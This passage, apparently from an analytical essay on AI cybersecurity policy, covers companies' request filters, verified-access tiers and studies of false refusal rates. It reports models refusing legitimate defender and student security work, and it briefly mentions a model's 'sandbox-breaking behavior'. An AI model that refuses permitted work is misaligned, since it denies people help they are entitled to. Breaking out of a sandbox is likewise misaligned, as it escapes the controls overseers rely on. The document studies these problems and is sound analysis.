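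| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Blocked it |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Blocked it |

Nearly everything that clearly fits Microsoft's low level counts as benign on this list. The water company summary counts as low-risk dual use, which matches the doubt about how to grade it. For published vulnerabilities, what an answer lets someone do matters more than where the information came from. A user may ask how an old flaw worked, but Anthropic blocks automated exploit writing, partly because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports.

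Anthropic also applies an uplift test to finding vulnerabilities. It wants to block the discovery of any that other widely available models cannot find, so a request could move from high risk to low risk as those models improve.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block some harmless requests. Under this "safety margin," as the company calls it, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes the filters less likely to miss a dangerous one. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models and has since relaxed some of its rules. With Opus 5, it began letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocked searching compiled programs for flaws, which is more common in attacks. Anthropic also allows source-code searches in Fable 5.1, whose filters make fewer mistakes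 than Fable 5's did at launch but still block more readily than Opus 5's.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The drop is an improvement only if most of the newly allowed requests are harmless, and the percentage does not measure that.

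OpenAI states its rules more broadly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says models should refuse or safely respond to requests that would enable "clear cyber abuse", and be as helpful as possible for legitimate defence and education. These rules plainly allow models to answer a student's question about a textbook attack. They give less guidance on a request to test whether a published flaw affects a particular computer, because the owner and an intruder might both ask for that.

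Google DeepMind's threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's list is a rule for grading models and does not determine whether Gemini should answer a particular question.

### Access for verified users

In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for defenders. In April, OpenAI added tiers that give more powerful capabilities to users who pass stricter checks. The highest tier gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview.

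OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues against restricting such models to very few partners, because attackers will use whatever tools they can get. The difference between the two companies has since narrowed. Anthropic reorganised its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) in October, and the program now accepts individuals as well as organisations and has three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
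|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

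Nobody needs approval to review code, fix known problems or sort through security alerts. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system so that others cannot use it), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose are off limits in every tier.

These checks exclude some legitimate users. The programme is not available on Anthropic's free plan, so a student on that plan gets only what the ordinary filters allow. Individual applicants need government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps data from most participants to look for misuse. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve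 military, intelligence or police customers.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may lose access because they cannot meet strict requirements. It also notes that verification can admit the wrong people, because credentials can be false and a trusted organisation can employ an untrustworthy person. Verification therefore doesn't prove good intentions, though it is a better guide to risk than a user's own description.

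Low-level help should not require verification, but in practice it is unclear which help counts as low-level. Anthropic's July list classed malware analysis (taking malware apart to see how it works) as benign. By October, the company was warning that its filters might interrupt this work and advising affected professionals to apply for access.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, introduced a measure of wrongful refusal for security requests:

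false refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

Researchers wrote harmless requests that might look malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while Code Llama 70B refused 70%. The researchers concluded that many models could answer borderline questions and still reject most requests for help with attacks. The models probably refuse everyday security questions less often, because the researchers chose these requests to look suspicious.

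*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real exchanges from an American competition in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so some refusals may have been the kind of general answer that OpenAI recommends.

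The models most often refused requests for help with system hardening (making a computer harder to break into), at 43.8%, and malware analysis, at 34.3%. They refused no requests for help with reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But these figures imply that only about one request in 20 contained such a word, so roughly seven in eight refusals involved requests without one.

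The models in that study date from 2024. Saebo and colleagues tested ten newer ones on 430 tasks, each built around a real or planted vulnerability. Each task consisted of three separate requests: to find and explain a flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit. Security experts judged how far each proof of concept would take an attacker. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and 157 lower-risk proofs of concept as safe, and the other 703 requests as risky.

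Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every proof of concept, which alone accounts for 27 percentage points. The rest came from requests to find and explain flaws, the part of the test closest to low-level help:

- GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of these 430 requests.
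- Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 209, or nearly half. Anthropic says all users can look for flaws in their own source code, but the programs in the test belonged to other people, which may have made the requests look more suspicious.

Each of the three open-weights models refused at most 10 of its 1,290 requests. An attacker who uses one of them will rarely be refused, while a defender whose employer allows only closed models may be refused often. The companies' filters caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so those models' refusal rates mostly reflect the filters and could change without any new training.

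None of the ten models did better overall than a simple rule of explaining flaws and refusing everything else. A better rule would have to separate safe proofs of concept from risky ones, which is difficult even for experts. Two experts rating the same proof of concept agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time. The test is also much harder than low-level help, because the models had to find flaws in code rather than explain published ones. Its refusal rates are likely to be well above those for questions about a public security notice.

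Simple questions can still trigger a filter. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, and receiving an error message about a possible violation of Anthropic's usage policy. One complaint is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and the published studies do not measure it for ordinary users.

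Refusals also affected half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial. Of those affected, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which is one in five of everyone with AI, or about 16 people. RAND found that refusals made participants less efficient. Not all of these refusals can fairly be called wrongful, because the participants were asking for help with attacks, even though they had permission. The refusals seem to have delayed most of the participants who met them without stopping them completely.

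### Ten malicious questions in 10,000

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 security questions, of which 10 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others:

malicious questions stopped = 10 × 0.90 = 9

legitimate questions blocked = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The filter blocks about 22 legitimate questions for every malicious one it blocks, so only 4% of its blocks are correct. Legitimate questions are so much more common that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 questions were malicious, the same filter would block 900 of them and 180 legitimate ones, so 83% of its blocks would be correct. If a larger share of the people who ask for working exploits are malicious, companies have good reason to filter those requests more strictly than requests for explanations.

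A stricter filter might catch all 10 malicious questions but wrongly block 5% of the rest. Stopping one more malicious question would then mean blocking about 300 more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off in tests of security requests to Claude Code, where Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

The right balance depends on what users can do after a filter blocks them. If the nine malicious users can find the same public fact with a search engine, the filter prevents almost nothing. The 200 legitimate users can search too, so many of them lose only a few minutes. But some asked a chatbot because they could not understand what they had found, and they may be the people who most need help. OpenAI reports that users send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. A filter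 that wrongly blocked 2% of those messages would leave more than 300,000 a month unanswered, some from people about to send money to a fraudster.

### Single questions and patterns of use

The case for answering public questions freely is strong when each question stands alone. Legitimate users greatly outnumber attackers, and public facts usually give an attacker little extra help. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose weighing five things:

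- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- the risk if someone used it offensively
- its technical complexity
- its benefit to defenders
- how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it.

An explanation of a public security notice does well by all these measures.

Linder and colleagues would judge a request by its technical content rather than its stated purpose, while Campbell and colleagues want models to pay more attention to intent. For a single question, content seems the safer guide because anyone can claim to be a defender. Such claims did not help in the competition study, where models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or a defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the others. Identity checks provide better evidence, but requiring them from someone who asks what a severity rating means would be absurd.

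Judging questions one at a time misses answers that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a user could assemble the water company summary by asking a series of innocent-looking questions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests watching for patterns, such as many questions in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques. OpenAI considers repeated behaviour when it enforces its rules. Its responses can include lowering a user's usage limits, checking their identity again and removing their access.

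Watching for patterns across a user's questions could also reduce wrongful blocking. Suppose each legitimate question has a 2% chance of looking suspicious, and a user asks 20 questions. If the company blocks every suspicious question, the user has a 33% chance of being blocked at least once. If it acts only when three or more of the 20 look suspicious, the chance falls to 0.7%. A user whose questions look suspicious half the time would still almost certainly reach three.

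In practice, suspicious-looking questions are not spread so evenly across users. A student preparing for a security exam might ask 20 of them in much the same order an attacker would, so the company would need to have a person review the case or respond at first with something milder than a ban. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and that it is hard to define abusive patterns without invading privacy or flagging honest research. Monitoring also comes too late to block the first few answers. That is acceptable for public facts, but a single working exploit can be enough for an attack, so companies still have to check each request for an exploit individually.
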